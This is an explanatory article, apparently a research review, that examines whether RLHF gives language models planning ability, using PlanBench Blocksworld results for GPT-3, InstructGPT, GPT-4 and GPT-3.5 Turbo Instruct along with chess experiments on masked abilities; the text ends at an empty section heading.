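# Does Training on Human Feedback Make Language Models Able to Plan? The Evidence from Planning Benchmarks

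## What a planning problem is and how training on human feedback works

Developers first train a large language model to predict text. Most then train it further on people's judgements of its answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF played a large part in turning text predictors into assistants such as ChatGPT, but researchers still disagree about which abilities it adds. One disputed ability is planning, which means finding a sequence of actions that leads from a given situation to a given goal.

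The claim at issue comes from *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (September 2024), by Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati of Arizona State University. They gave ten chat models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google the same 600 puzzles about stacking blocks. The best model solved 62.6 percent, but no model reached 5 percent when the puzzles used misleading words for the same moves. The researchers described the models as "fine-tuned via RLHF" and maintained that planning "cannot be generally and robustly solved by approximate retrieval alone", meaning by recalling and patching together patterns from the training text. Later models, which were also trained with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, have since matched or beaten specialised planning programs on newly made competition problems. It is less clear how much human feedback contributed to either the earlier failure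 or the later success.

In the 2024 result, ten models trained with RLHF failed a planning test. This is only weak evidence that RLHF does not produce the ability to plan, because the researchers had no versions of the models from before RLHF to test on the same problems. Without that comparison, the failure could come from the text the models first learned from, their size, having no room to reason before answering, or RLHF itself. Valmeekam and colleagues never quite claim that RLHF fails to produce the ability to plan. They mention RLHF in a parenthesis that identifies the models they mean, and their criticism is about retrieval.

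### Facts, actions and goals

Planning has been part of AI research since the field began, and its researchers have an exact notion of what counts as a plan. The simplest case is the classical planning problem, in which the planner knows the whole situation and every action has a certain outcome. Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues (2022), in *PlanBench*, the paper that introduced the benchmark behind the 600 puzzles, define such a problem as a triple ⟨D, I, G⟩: a domain, an initial state and a goal. The domain supplies a set of facts that can be true or false, and a set of actions. Each action a comes with three sets of facts:

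- pre(a), its preconditions, which must hold before anyone can take the action
- add(a), its add effects, which the action makes true
- del(a), its delete effects, which the action makes false

A state s is the set of all facts true at one moment. The rules allow action a in state s when pre(a) ⊆ s, and taking it produces the new state

s′ = (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a)

Applying an action removes the deleted facts from the state, then adds the new ones. A plan is a sequence of actions. It is valid if the rules allow each action when it comes up and the final state contains every fact in G. Facts outside G may be true or false in the final state.

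Researchers usually write this in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, a formal notation from 1998. A PDDL file describes each action once, as a template with blanks for the objects, so a single entry for "pick up" covers every block. Blocksworld, the domain of the 600 puzzles, has one hand, a table, some blocks and four action templates. A block is "clear" when nothing sits on it and the hand is not holding it.

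| Action | Preconditions | Add effects | Delete effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up x | x is clear; x is on the table; hand is empty | hand holds x | x is clear; x is on the table; hand is empty |
| Put down x | hand holds x | x is clear; x is on the table; hand is empty | hand holds x |
| Unstack x from y | x is on y; x is clear; hand is empty | hand holds x; y is clear | x is on y; x is clear; hand is empty |
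| Stack x on y | hand holds x; y is clear | x is on y; x is clear; hand is empty | hand holds x; y is clear |

One problem from the benchmark has four blocks. Blue sits on orange, while orange, red and yellow stand on the table. Blue, red and yellow are clear and the hand is empty. The goal is a single fact, that orange is on blue. The benchmark's own solution takes four actions:

1. Unstack blue from orange. Blue is on orange, blue is clear and the hand is empty, so all three preconditions hold. Afterwards the hand holds blue, and orange has become clear.
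2. Put down blue. The only precondition is that the hand holds it. Blue is now on the table and clear, and the hand is empty again.
3. Pick up orange. Orange must be clear (step 1 made it so), on the table (it has been there all along) and the hand must be empty (step 2 emptied it).
4. Stack orange on blue. The hand holds orange and blue is clear. The resulting state contains the goal.

The difficulty in planning, though slight in this example, is that each action has to create the conditions a later one needs. Without step 2, step 3 fails because the hand is full. Stacking blue on red at step 2, instead of putting it on the table, gives another valid plan of the same length.

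These are very small problems. Four blocks can stand on a table in 73 arrangements and five blocks in 501. Twenty blocks have more than 10²⁰ arrangements.

An invalid plan can look just as sensible as a valid one. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023) includes an example from GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of that year. Red sits on blue, yellow sits on orange, and the goal is orange on red. GPT-4 received the problem in PDDL, with letters for the blocks, and its answer amounts to this: unstack red from blue, put down red, pick up orange, stack orange on red. The third action breaks a precondition, because orange is not clear while yellow is on top of it. A valid plan uses the same four verbs in the same order but takes apart the other tower: unstack yellow from orange, put down yellow, pick up orange, stack orange on red. GPT-4's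 plan had the outline of a solution but cleared the wrong block. Given the same problem in English, GPT-4 took both towers apart and produced a valid plan of six actions.

### Checking a plan and finding one

A validator is a program that checks whether a plan works. The usual one, VAL, starts from the initial state and goes through the actions in order, checking each action's preconditions and then updating the facts. After the last action, it compares the final state with the goal. If an action's preconditions are not met, VAL identifies the step and the missing fact. If every action can be carried out but the goal is still false at the end, it identifies the unmet goal.

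Language models mostly answer in English, so Valmeekam and colleagues put a translator in front of VAL. The prompt asks for one action per line, and a set of templates turns each line back into PDDL. VAL then accepts or rejects the whole plan, with no credit for being nearly right. A model's score is the share of problems for which its plan is valid. The plan need not match the reference solution or be the shortest possible, which is why GPT-4's six-action answer counted as a success where four actions would have done. (PlanBench has a separate task for finding the cheapest plan.)

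If the software cannot extract a plan from the model's reply, the problem counts as failed, so a score measures both planning and the ability to reply in the requested form. Training on example answers and human preferences improves the second ability, since much of its purpose is to make models reply as people ask. A chat model could therefore outscore the text predictor it came from without planning any better.

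A classical planner is a program that finds plans, whereas a validator only checks them. The planner takes the PDDL description, works out which states each allowed action would lead to, and searches for a state that satisfies the goal. Large problems have too many states to check them all, so planners estimate how far each state is from the goal and explore the most promising ones first. One common way to estimate this distance is to solve an easier version of the problem, for instance one in which actions have no delete effects, so a fact stays true once it becomes true.

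Valmeekam and colleagues report that Fast Downward, a well-known classical planner, solved all 600 of the 2024 puzzles in an average of 0.265 seconds each on a personal computer. Its plans are also guaranteed to be correct, because it only combines allowed actions. This makes it a demanding standard for language models, but also an odd one, because it can only solve planning problems that someone has already written in PDDL. Stacking five blocks is not a practical use for a language model, but the puzzles are a useful test because they have exact answers and should be easy for a system that can work out consequences from stated rules.

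### The stages of training

The ten models that failed had all been through the standard training sequence, which Lambert (2025) describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook he continues to update. The sequence starts with a base model, which has learned only to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of documents. If asked for the capital of France, a base model may continue with similar questions about other countries, because documents often contain lists of such questions.

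Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next. The model still predicts text, but the text now consists of prompts followed by good answers, which it learns to imitate. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used about 13,000 prompts at this stage to train OpenAI's InstructGPT, and much later work followed its method.

The developers then build a reward model. People see several answers to the same prompt and rank them, and a second network learns to predict their choices. Write x for the prompt, y₁ and y₂ for two answers, and r(x, y) for the number that the reward model gives an answer. The model's estimate of the chance that a person prefers y₁ is

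P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The predicted chance that a person prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. If the rewards are equal, the chance is 50 percent, and if the first response's reward is higher by 2, the chance that a person prefers it is about 88 percent. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible. InstructGPT's reward model learned from rankings of responses to 33,000 prompts.

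In the last stage the language model writes answers to new prompts (31,000 of them for InstructGPT), the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm shifts the language model towards answers that score well. The objective is to find the model π that maximises

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x) )

Here π(·|x) is the probability that the model being trained gives to each possible answer to prompt x. E is the average over prompts x from the training set and answers y drawn from π, and r is the reward model from the previous stage. The reference model π_ref is the starting point, normally the model after SFT. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) over answers drawn from π. It is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as they diverge. The constant β sets how strongly divergence is penalized, so the smaller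 it is, the further the model can move from its starting point to increase reward.

The penalty exists because the reward model only approximates people's opinions. Without some restraint, the language model would find answers that score highly but that people would not like. The first term contains a prediction of human approval, so a plan's validity counts only as far as the raters' preferences reflect it.

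InstructGPT's raters seldom had to check a plan. Ouyang and colleagues sorted the customer prompts used for the reward model into ten categories. Open-ended text generation made up 45.6 percent, general questions 12.4 percent and brainstorming 11.2 percent. Smaller categories included chat, rewriting and summarising. There was no category for planning, though some of the others may have included planning requests. These figures describe one model from 2022, and the mix may have been different for the ten chat models of 2024.

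By 2024 the phrase "fine-tuned via RLHF" had also become imprecise. Lambert describes later recipes with many rounds of SFT, preference training and other steps. He thinks preference training mainly changes style, with a smaller gain in capability, and that lighter recipes mostly draw out what the base model already contains. But he rejects the idea that all such training is superficial. If he is right about lighter recipes, a chat model's failure at planning may reflect its base model more than the feedback it received. This is another reason to be careful with the wide reading of the 2024 result.

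Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a term introduced in *Tulu 3* (2024), keeps the RLHF objective but replaces the reward model with a program that checks the answer. The model receives a fixed reward α for a correct answer and 0 for any other. The method suits mathematics, where a program can compare the final answer with the known one, and a plan validator could do the same kind of checking for plans. Reasoning models are models trained by reinforcement learning to write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and RLVR is the main method for making them.

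### What robust planning requires

A model that solves the blue-and-orange problem might have worked out the solution, or it might have been trained on many similar problems. The word "robustly" in the 2024 claim is meant to distinguish these cases. Valmeekam and colleagues do not define the word in one place, but their experiments and the earlier PlanBench work suggest five tests for it.

A planning problem can be reworded without changing its logic. In Mystery Blocksworld, "pick up" becomes "attack", "unstack" becomes "feast", and an empty hand becomes "harmony". The four-action plan above becomes "feast b from c, succumb b, attack c, overcome c from b". A classical planner handles both versions alike, since it never uses the meaning of a name. Drew McDermott brought disguised domains of this kind into the International Planning Competition in 1998 to check that the competing programs did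 not depend on familiar ones. The test is harder for a language model, which has to set aside the associations of the misleading words. Failure shows that the model relies on familiar language, though it may still do some reasoning.

Larger problems test whether a method that works on small ones keeps working. The 600 puzzles have three to five blocks and need between 2 and 16 steps. For a harder set, Valmeekam and colleagues used 6 to 20 blocks and plans of at least 20 steps. Some decline in accuracy is expected, since one wrong step ruins the plan. A model that got each step right 98 percent of the time, independently, would complete a 4-step plan 92 percent of the time and a 40-step plan 45 percent of the time. A decline is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks a method, though one much steeper than this is stronger evidence.

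A new domain changes the rules. In PlanBench's Logistics domain, trucks carry packages within cities and aeroplanes carry them between cities. If a model's skill at stacking blocks does not carry over to moving packages, it does not show the general planning ability that the 2024 claim was about.

A planning test can also use unreachable goals, since a system that understands the rules should be able to tell when no plan exists. Valmeekam and colleagues took 100 solvable problems and added a condition to each goal that made it impossible to satisfy. One goal, for example, required block c to be on block d and block d to be on block c. The correct answer is that the problem has no solution. The test also needs solvable problems, because otherwise a model could pass by always giving that answer.

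Fresh instances are problems generated after the model's training ended. Researchers use them to rule out contamination, which occurs when the training data contains test problems or close copies of them. Lambert describes two common ways this happens. Developers collect training text from public websites, where benchmarks are posted, and users paste test questions into chat services whose logs may be used to train later models. Developers can search their data for runs of words that also appear in a test, and the Tülu 3 team found that several popular training sets overlapped with well-known benchmarks. But such a search easily misses a problem with the same structure and different numbers, and outsiders can't run it on a model whose training data is secret.

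PlanBench is exposed to all of this. Its problems and the code that generates them have been on a public website for years, and the Arizona group has tested one new model after another on the same 600 Blocksworld problems since 2022. Scores on a fixed public set tend to rise over time for reasons unrelated to planning, which is why Valmeekam and colleagues call such a score only an upper bound on performance. That is a little too strong, because a badly formatted answer can lower a score, but they are right to worry about inflated scores. Contamination explains a model's success more easily than its failure, so a high score on these 600 problems needs support from other evidence, while the poor results of the 2024 chat models still count against them.

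Fresh problems help less when they are small. The blocks differ only in colour, so a newly generated four-block puzzle is quite likely to be an old one with the colours swapped. Fresh problems are most useful when they are also large or set in an unfamiliar domain.

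## GPT-3, InstructGPT and GPT-4 on 600 block-stacking problems

The Arizona group first tested a language model on block stacking in 2022, two years before the paper that made the claim about RLHF. Over the next year, the models available to it ranged from GPT-3, a base model, to GPT-4, which was trained with SFT and RLHF. Newer models have since beaten every score from that period, but the results still matter here because they include models with and without human-feedback training.

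GPT-3 solved three of the 500 Blocksworld problems that Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues gave it in *Large Language Models Still Can't Plan* (2022), an early version of the PlanBench paper. They said they were not ruling out better results from another language model. In 2023 the group tested newer models on the set of 600 problems.

### The prompts and the scores

The 600 problems came from an International Planning Competition problem generator, and most can be solved in eight steps or fewer. The one-shot prompt contains the rules of Blocksworld in English, one solved problem whose plan closes with an end marker, and a new problem to solve in the same format. The researchers set the temperature, which controls the randomness of word choice, to zero, so the model always chose the most likely next word. They ran each problem once.

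Valmeekam and colleagues tested five OpenAI models this way in 2023.

| Name in the study | OpenAI's model | Had RLHF? | Solved, of 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | davinci | No (base model) | 6 (1%) |
| InstructGPT-3 | text-davinci-002 | No (SFT only) | 41 (6.8%) |
| Instruct-GPT3.5 | uncertain | uncertain | 54 (9%) |
| GPT-3.5 | the ChatGPT model | Yes | 37 (6.1%) |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4, spring 2023 | Yes | 206 (34.3%) |

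At scores this low, a gap of up to about 18 problems could be due to chance, so the three models in the middle are hard to tell apart. The gaps separating them from the models above and below are much too large to be due to chance. GPT-3 and InstructGPT-3 solved no five-block problems, and none of their valid plans had more than eight steps.

Logistics was harder. GPT-4 solved 28 of 200 problems (14 percent), InstructGPT-3 solved three and GPT-3.5 solved one.

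GPT-4 solved 206 Blocksworld problems with a solved example in the prompt and 210 without one. It solved only 75 when the one-shot prompt was in PDDL, and under 3 percent when the prompt was in English but used different words for the moves. In another variant, the example spelled out the state before and after every action, and GPT-4 had to do the same in its answer. It solved 214 problems, only eight more than with the plain example. GPT-4's failures were therefore not only due to a lack of space to work through the problems, although reasoning models now learn to do much more than fill in a template.

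### Which of these models had RLHF

The second model in the table may not have had RLHF, although the name InstructGPT suggests it did and many people outside OpenAI believed so for most of 2022. OpenAI's announcement of InstructGPT, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), says in a footnote that the versions available to customers came from a "similar but slightly different training method".

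*Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that text-davinci-002 was not trained with RLHF. Its writer had spent months attributing the model's odd behaviour to RLHF before learning this. OpenAI soon published an index of its models, which explained that text-davinci-002 had been trained to imitate answers that people wrote and model answers that raters had given 7 out of 7. OpenAI's later public list, which *OpenAI models overview GPT 3 vs 4* (2023) reproduces, also describes the model as "trained with supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning". Its successor, text-davinci-003, was the first in the series trained with a reward model and reinforcement learning. Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?* also describes this difference between the two models.

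Human raters still influenced text-davinci-002, because they chose the answers it learned to imitate. Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, said those answers came from a mix of previously trained models. If some of those models were trained with RLHF, text-davinci-002 may have acquired some of the effects of RLHF by imitating their answers.

OpenAI has said that both ChatGPT and GPT-4 were trained with RLHF. The name "Instruct-GPT3.5" could mean either text-davinci-003, which was also trained with RLHF, or GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, which OpenAI released in September 2023. So of the four tuned models in the table, two were certainly trained with RLHF, one certainly was not, and one may have been.

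### Separating tuning from size and data

GPT-3 and InstructGPT-3 have different base models, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of tuning. OpenAI built InstructGPT-3 (text-davinci-002) on code-davinci-002, a newer base model in the GPT-3.5 series. The company trained that series on text and code from before the last quarter of 2021 (AIwire, 2022). The rise from 6 problems solved to 41 could come from the newer base, the tuning or both. The open base model BLOOM, which is about as large as GPT-3, solved 4 of 250 problems in a test that Valmeekam and colleagues published in February 2023. Base models of that size and generation seem to score between 1 and 2 percent, regardless of developer.

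Results from PlanBench's other tasks make it unlikely that GPT-3 scored low because VAL couldn't read its plans. In some of these tasks, the new problem is the example with its goal restated, so a model can succeed by copying the example's plan. The counts below are from Valmeekam and colleagues for the two older models and from the final version of PlanBench for GPT-4.

| One-shot task, 600 problems each | GPT-3 | InstructGPT-3 | GPT-4 |
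|---|---|---|---|
| Solve a new problem | 6 | 41 | 206 |
| Same problem as the example, goal facts reordered | 460 | 467 | 461 |
| Same problem, with a partial goal now given in full | 122 | 363 | 348 |
| Problem that needs only the first part of the example's plan | 0 | 102 | 392 |
| Make a new plan after an unexpected change | 47 | 40 | 289 |

GPT-3 copied the example's plan correctly 460 times out of 600, so it could produce a plan that the software could read. Formatting can therefore explain only a small part of its failure on new problems.

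The table also suggests that InstructGPT-3 and GPT-4 improved in different ways. InstructGPT-3's largest gains over GPT-3 are on tasks where the prompt already contains the answer, and it did no better than GPT-3 at replanning. It seems to have become better at using its prompt but only slightly better at planning. GPT-4 was no better than InstructGPT-3 at copying, but it solved five times as many new problems and seven times as many replanning problems.

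The closest test of RLHF itself compares InstructGPT-3, which solved 41 of the 600 problems, with the GPT-3.5 chat model, which solved 37. Both belong to the GPT-3.5 series, but only the chat model had reinforcement learning. If RLHF had a large effect on block stacking in either direction, it should show here, and it doesn't. The comparison is loose, though, because OpenAI also trained the chat model for conversation and never said whether the two models were the same size. Their scores may also be too low to reveal much.

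The score rose from 37 for GPT-3.5 to 206 for GPT-4. Both models were trained with RLHF, so its presence alone cannot explain the rise. A larger base model, more or better training data, and more careful human feedback could each explain it, but OpenAI has disclosed too little about GPT-4 to choose between them.

OpenAI did not expect the feedback stage to add much new ability. It wrote in 2022 that InstructGPT's training "unlocks" capabilities that GPT-3 already had, and that the training had a limited capacity to add others because it used less than 2 percent of the computation and data of pretraining. Leike similarly said that text-davinci-003 scored higher with human raters "without being fundamentally more capable", according to The Decoder's *GPT-3.5*. The flat middle of the 2023 results is consistent with this view, but also with many other explanations.

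A cleaner experiment, possible at the time, would have given the same 600 problems to code-davinci-002 (a base model), text-davinci-002 (a version with SFT) and text-davinci-003 (a version with RLHF). This would have come close to isolating the effect of each training stage. Outsiders can no longer run the test because OpenAI withdrew text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, along with GPT-3 itself, on January 4, 2024, under the schedule in its *GPT-4 API general availability*.

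### How people did

A score of 34 percent is hard to interpret unless we know how difficult the problems are for people. Valmeekam and colleagues recruited 50 participants and gave each a single Blocksworld problem, picked at random from the models' test problems. The participants read the same rules as the models and worked through an example. They wrote a plan in their own words, then rebuilt it by choosing actions from a list so that software could check it. Participants received a bonus if their plan was valid.

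Of the 50 participants, 39 (78 percent) produced a valid plan, and 35 of those plans were as short as possible, although participants weren't asked for the shortest plan. All 11 failed plans contained an action that the rules did not allow. With only 50 people, the true rate could be between about 65 and 87 percent. In a later study, 39 of a second group of 49 people (80 percent) produced valid plans.

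People clearly did better than GPT-4, but they had better conditions. The researchers advised them to have pen and paper ready, and the consent form allowed about half an hour for the session, whereas GPT-4 had to write its plan straight away in the main test. About a fifth of the participants still gave an invalid plan for a problem with at most five blocks. This doesn't show that those people can't plan, so the models' failures should be interpreted with similar caution.

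### How wrong GPT-4's plans were

GPT-4 solved 34 percent of the problems, but many of its failed plans could have been nearly correct. To check, Valmeekam and colleagues rescored the plans under three looser sets of rules. One ignored preconditions, so that any action could happen at any time. Another ignored delete effects, and the third ignored both.

The third version is very lenient because it treats the final state as the starting facts plus everything that any action in the plan adds. If the goal is orange on red, a plan passes as long as "stack orange on red" appears somewhere in it. GPT-4's plan in the previous section, which cleared the wrong block before stacking orange on red, would pass.

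About 39 percent of GPT-4's plans still failed because they left out a stacking move that can be read almost directly from the goal, so they were not near misses. If the same share holds for the English prompts alone, where about 34 percent of plans were fully valid, then roughly a quarter of the plans for those prompts contained the right stacking moves but had errors in other steps.

A separate experiment also found that the failed plans could be useful starting points for LPG, a classical planner that repairs the flaws in a rough plan one at a time. In Blocksworld, LPG needed an average of 15.8 search steps from an empty plan, 20.1 from a random plan and 8.9 from GPT-4's plan. InstructGPT-3's plans barely helped, with an average of 14.5 steps. In Logistics, GPT-4's plans cut the search from 77.5 steps to 51.3.

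GPT-3.5 might have had partial success of this kind on new problems despite its low score, but the researchers ran LPG only on plans from GPT-4 and InstructGPT-3.

### Letting GPT-4 correct its plans

If GPT-4's plans are often partly right, it might be able to repair them when given the errors. From each domain, the researchers took 50 problems that GPT-4 had failed to solve with the one-shot English prompt. They sent GPT-4 VAL's error message and asked for a new plan, repeating this for up to 15 rounds.

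| Domain | Solved within 15 rounds | Average rounds when solved |
|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 41 of 50 (82%) | 3.68 |
| Logistics | 35 of 50 (70%) | 3.31 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 5 of 50 (10%) | 7.0 |

If the 50 Blocksworld problems are typical of GPT-4's failures, GPT-4 and VAL together would solve about 88 percent of the full set. People managed 78 percent, but they had only one try and no error messages.

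Valmeekam and colleagues automated the feedback because a person who prompts a model and knows the answer can steer the model towards it without noticing. They call this the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language. VAL cannot steer a model this way, since it only reports errors and never suggests a move.

The argument that GPT-4 could plan all along and only needed prompting rests on the fact that it wrote every plan itself. After an error message such as "the red block is not clear", it still had to work out which block was in the way, where to put it and how to change the rest of the plan. A system with no grasp of the rules should gain little from such messages.

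But VAL contributed a good deal by keeping track of the state and determining when to stop. GPT-4 tracked the state badly. On PlanBench, it correctly gave the state resulting from a sequence of actions in 191 of 600 problems. It also could not have reliably determined when to stop, since it correctly judged and explained the validity of a plan in only 352 of 600 cases.

Repeated attempts help even a solver that learns nothing from its errors. A solver that ignored every message and had an 11 percent chance of success on each new try would also solve 82 percent of the problems within 15 tries, but its successes would take about 6 rounds on average, while GPT-4's took 3.68. The difference is some evidence that GPT-4 used the messages, but not strong evidence, because a mixture of easy and hard problems would also produce early successes. A better test would have included a second group of problems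 on which GPT-4 was told only that its plan was wrong.

In one published exchange, GPT-4 quickly repairs a single broken step but needs many tries to correct the order of the whole plan. Four blocks stand in a single tower, with yellow on red, red on orange and orange on blue. The goal is red on yellow and yellow on blue. GPT-4's first plan tries to move red while yellow is still on top of it, which it fixes immediately after the error message. It then repeatedly puts red on yellow before moving yellow onto blue, and VAL rejects the plan three times in a row because yellow is not clear. GPT-4 finally builds the tower from the bottom up on its eighth attempt.

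The Mystery Blocksworld result counts most against a general hidden ability, because it shows that GPT-4's gains from feedback depended heavily on familiar words. The problems have the same logic as ordinary Blocksworld and VAL's messages contain the same information, yet GPT-4 solved only 5 of 50. In one exchange, it declared a reachable goal impossible after six error messages and repeated this until the rounds ran out.

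The experiment tested only GPT-4, so it cannot show whether RLHF helped or hindered. Chat training may well have made the corrections possible, since it teaches a model to treat a complaint as a request for a better answer. A base model given the same messages might have continued the text with more complaints.

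## Did chat training hide a planning ability? The test of GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 might have been able to plan before OpenAI turned them into chat models. Chat training seldom rewards valid plans, and it could have damaged this ability so that no prompt can recover it, or left it intact but made the usual prompts fail to elicit it. In either case, RLHF or some other part of chat training would be a cause of the poor planning scores, and the scores would be poor evidence of what models learn from text.

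If chat training damaged the ability to plan, the base model should have that ability and the tuned model should lack it whatever the prompt, whereas a masked ability should return with the right prompt or a little more training. The idea that chat training hides an ability got its best support from chess in September 2023.

### Chess at 1800 Elo

That month OpenAI released GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a completion model, which continues text instead of replying to messages. On its page for the model, *gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct*, OpenAI claims only "similar capabilities as GPT-3 era models". But Slatton (2023) announced on Twitter on September 18 that it played chess at about 1800 Elo, the level of a strong club player. It beat the chess engine Stockfish at a setting Slatton put at 1700 and lost respectably at 2000. Slatton had earlier failed to get GPT-4 to play at even 1000, and concluded that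 only the "RLHF'd chat models" were bad at chess. Another user in the thread had the model play 180 games and found that 99.7 percent of its 8,000 moves were legal.

The legal moves are more relevant to planning than the rating. A legal move is like an action whose preconditions hold, and to find one the model has to work out where the pieces are from the list of moves so far. GPT-4 often lost track of the state in Blocksworld, but a model that can keep track of a chessboard through a long game should be able to keep track of five blocks.

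But Slatton's comparison changed the prompt as well as the model. GPT-4 had received wordy instructions, descriptions of the board and room to reason. The Instruct model received what looked like the record of a grandmaster game, in chess-database notation, and continued it.

In *Playing chess with large language models*, Carlini (2023) found the same contrast. GPT-4 made illegal moves in every full game, while the Instruct model beat him. He suspects the Instruct model plays well because most games people post online are good, so predicting the next move is close to choosing a good one. In one of two experiments that fit this explanation, he began a joke opening in which White brings out the king on the second move, and the model answered with the same terrible move, as people do when they play that opening for fun.

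In the other, Carlini gave the model chess puzzles. Each position came with either the moves of the real game or a legal but absurd sequence of moves leading to the same position. The model solved only about half as many puzzles after the absurd sequences. The sequence would make little difference to a chess engine, since the best move depends only on the position. Carlini could not tell whether the model was imitating weaker players or had lost track of the board. In both cases its skill depended on familiar kinds of game records, much as GPT-4's block stacking depended on familiar words.

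### The planning test and its missing scores

On September 22 Kambhampati posted that his students had tried the new model on planning. He reported that GPT-3.5 apparently had no planning ability to begin with, so RLHF had not destroyed it. The text of the post doesn't include scores, prompts or the number of problems.

The 2023 results list 54 valid plans under the name "Instruct-GPT3.5", which may be GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct but could also be text-davinci-003. The slides for a later talk, *Can LLMs Reason & Plan?* (Kambhampati, 2024), repeat that figure under the same name and add results for two versions of Mystery Blocksworld, on which the model solved 4 and 5 problems out of 600. If the 54 plans came from GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, the completion model was at best slightly better than the GPT-3.5 chat model, which solved 37 problems. The gap should have been large if chat training had hidden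 much planning ability. If the plans came from text-davinci-003, the post is the only evidence about GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct.

Kambhampati's conclusion also depends on the Instruct model being GPT-3.5 as it was before RLHF, which it probably wasn't. OpenAI's release email, reproduced in full in Durner's *OpenAI's GPT 3.5 Instruct Model Announcement*, describes the model as "trained similarly to previous Instruct models such as the text-davinci series". That series includes models with and without RLHF, so the email rules out a base model but doesn't settle whether OpenAI used RLHF. Slatton's description of the model as a "pure completion model" refers to how people use it, not how OpenAI trained it.

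If OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct with only SFT, the planning test is some evidence that RLHF did not hide a planning ability, although SFT could already have damaged one. If OpenAI also used RLHF, the test compares two models that both had RLHF, so it cannot show what GPT-3.5 could do before RLHF. The chess result would also count against Slatton's explanation, because a model with RLHF would be playing chess at an 1800 Elo level.

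Outsiders can't settle this by running the test again. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page set September 28, 2026 as the shutdown date for GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct.

### An advantage on household tasks

Kambhampati's own group later published a comparison that seems to support masking much more strongly. Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, tested models on AlfWorld, a text game built on a PDDL domain. A typical task is to find a spray bottle and put it on the toilet. The player has to search because, unlike in Blocksworld, they can't see where everything is at the start.

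The prompts used a method called ReAct and included two solved examples that mix actions with written thoughts. The researchers then varied the examples. The table gives the percentage of tasks each model solved, based on 134 tasks for the two GPT-3.5 models and 60 for the others.

| Examples in the prompt | GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | GPT-3.5 Turbo (chat) | GPT-4 (chat) | Claude 3 Opus (chat) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
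| Both of the same kind as the task | 44.7 | 27.6 | 23.3 | 56.6 |
| Same kind, objects renamed with synonyms | 47.6 | 1.6 | 13.3 | 50 |
| One of the same kind, one of another | 17.9 | 28.3 | 16.6 | 60 |
| Both of another kind | 5.2 | 1.6 | 0 | 6.6 |

With ordinary examples, the Instruct model beat the chat version of GPT-3.5 by 17 points and GPT-4 by 21, margins too large to attribute to chance. This is a striking reversal, because GPT-4 was much better than the chat version of GPT-3.5 at stacking blocks. Someone who believed in masking could reasonably cite this as a planning task that the completion model can do and the chat models can't.

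The third row makes that hard to believe. Replacing one of the two examples with an example of another kind of task cut the Instruct model's score by more than half but left the GPT-3.5 chat model's score where it was, which put the chat model ahead. All the tasks share the same rules and most of the same actions, so the change should hardly affect a model that planned from the rules. In a further test, the Instruct model's score fell from 52 percent to 9 percent when the examples showed how to put away one object and the task was to put away two.

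The Instruct model's advantage seems to lie in continuing a pattern already in the prompt, which a completion model should be good at. It also made fewer basic errors, following a written thought with an invalid action 40 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent for the GPT-3.5 chat model. Chat training may well have weakened an ability in the chat models, but that ability looks more like copying than planning. Claude 3 Opus, a chat model, had the best score with ordinary examples.

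### Dynomight's chess experiments

The chess puzzle came up again in November 2024, when the blogger Dynomight played 13 language models against Stockfish on its easiest setting. GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct excelled and the rest did badly. Hackaday's *Playing Chess Against LLMs And The Mystery Of Instruct Models* (2024) notes that every model got the same query. According to Dataconomy (2024), the models that did badly included both the base and the tuned version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. If chat training were the whole problem, the base version should have played well.

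Dynomight considered four explanations, which the forum post *[Link] Something weird is happening with LLMs and chess by dynomight* lists:

- large base models can play chess, and instruction tuning destroys the ability
- OpenAI trained the Instruct model on more chess games
- some network designs suit chess better than others
- different kinds of training data compete with each other

Dynomight had assumed that base models were decent at chess, and was surprised by how small the gap between base and chat versions was outside OpenAI's models. One reader objected that Dynomight had given the base models instructions, when the normal way to test a base model is to give it text to continue. The objection is fair, and it means the Llama result may understate the base model's ability.

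A second round of experiments a week later did more to distinguish between the explanations. Willison (2024) describes how Dynomight got GPT-4o, a chat model, to play almost as well as the Instruct model. The two most helpful changes were including three examples of a game so far with a valid next move, and having GPT-4o repeat the whole list of moves before adding its own. A better prompt restored GPT-4o's chess ability, so the ability had been masked, not destroyed by tuning, and the chat format seems to have caused much of the masking. The earlier forum post *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT* also suggests masking. It describes a prompt that got ChatGPT to play legal chess, and that helped GPT-3.5 much more than GPT-4.

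The masked chess ability probably came from the training data. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), an OpenAI paper that Willison cites, reports that GPT-4's pretraining data included chess games, all between players rated 1800 or higher. OpenAI has not published the same detail about the Instruct model, but it is reasonable to guess that it learned from similar records. Data alone doesn't explain why GPT-4 played so badly in 2023, but the data and the chat format together explain most of the pattern. OpenAI's models learned chess from game records, and chat prompts made those records hard to continue.

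No records like those exist for Blocksworld's block-stacking problems, so there is much less for a chat format to hide.

### The same model before and after tuning

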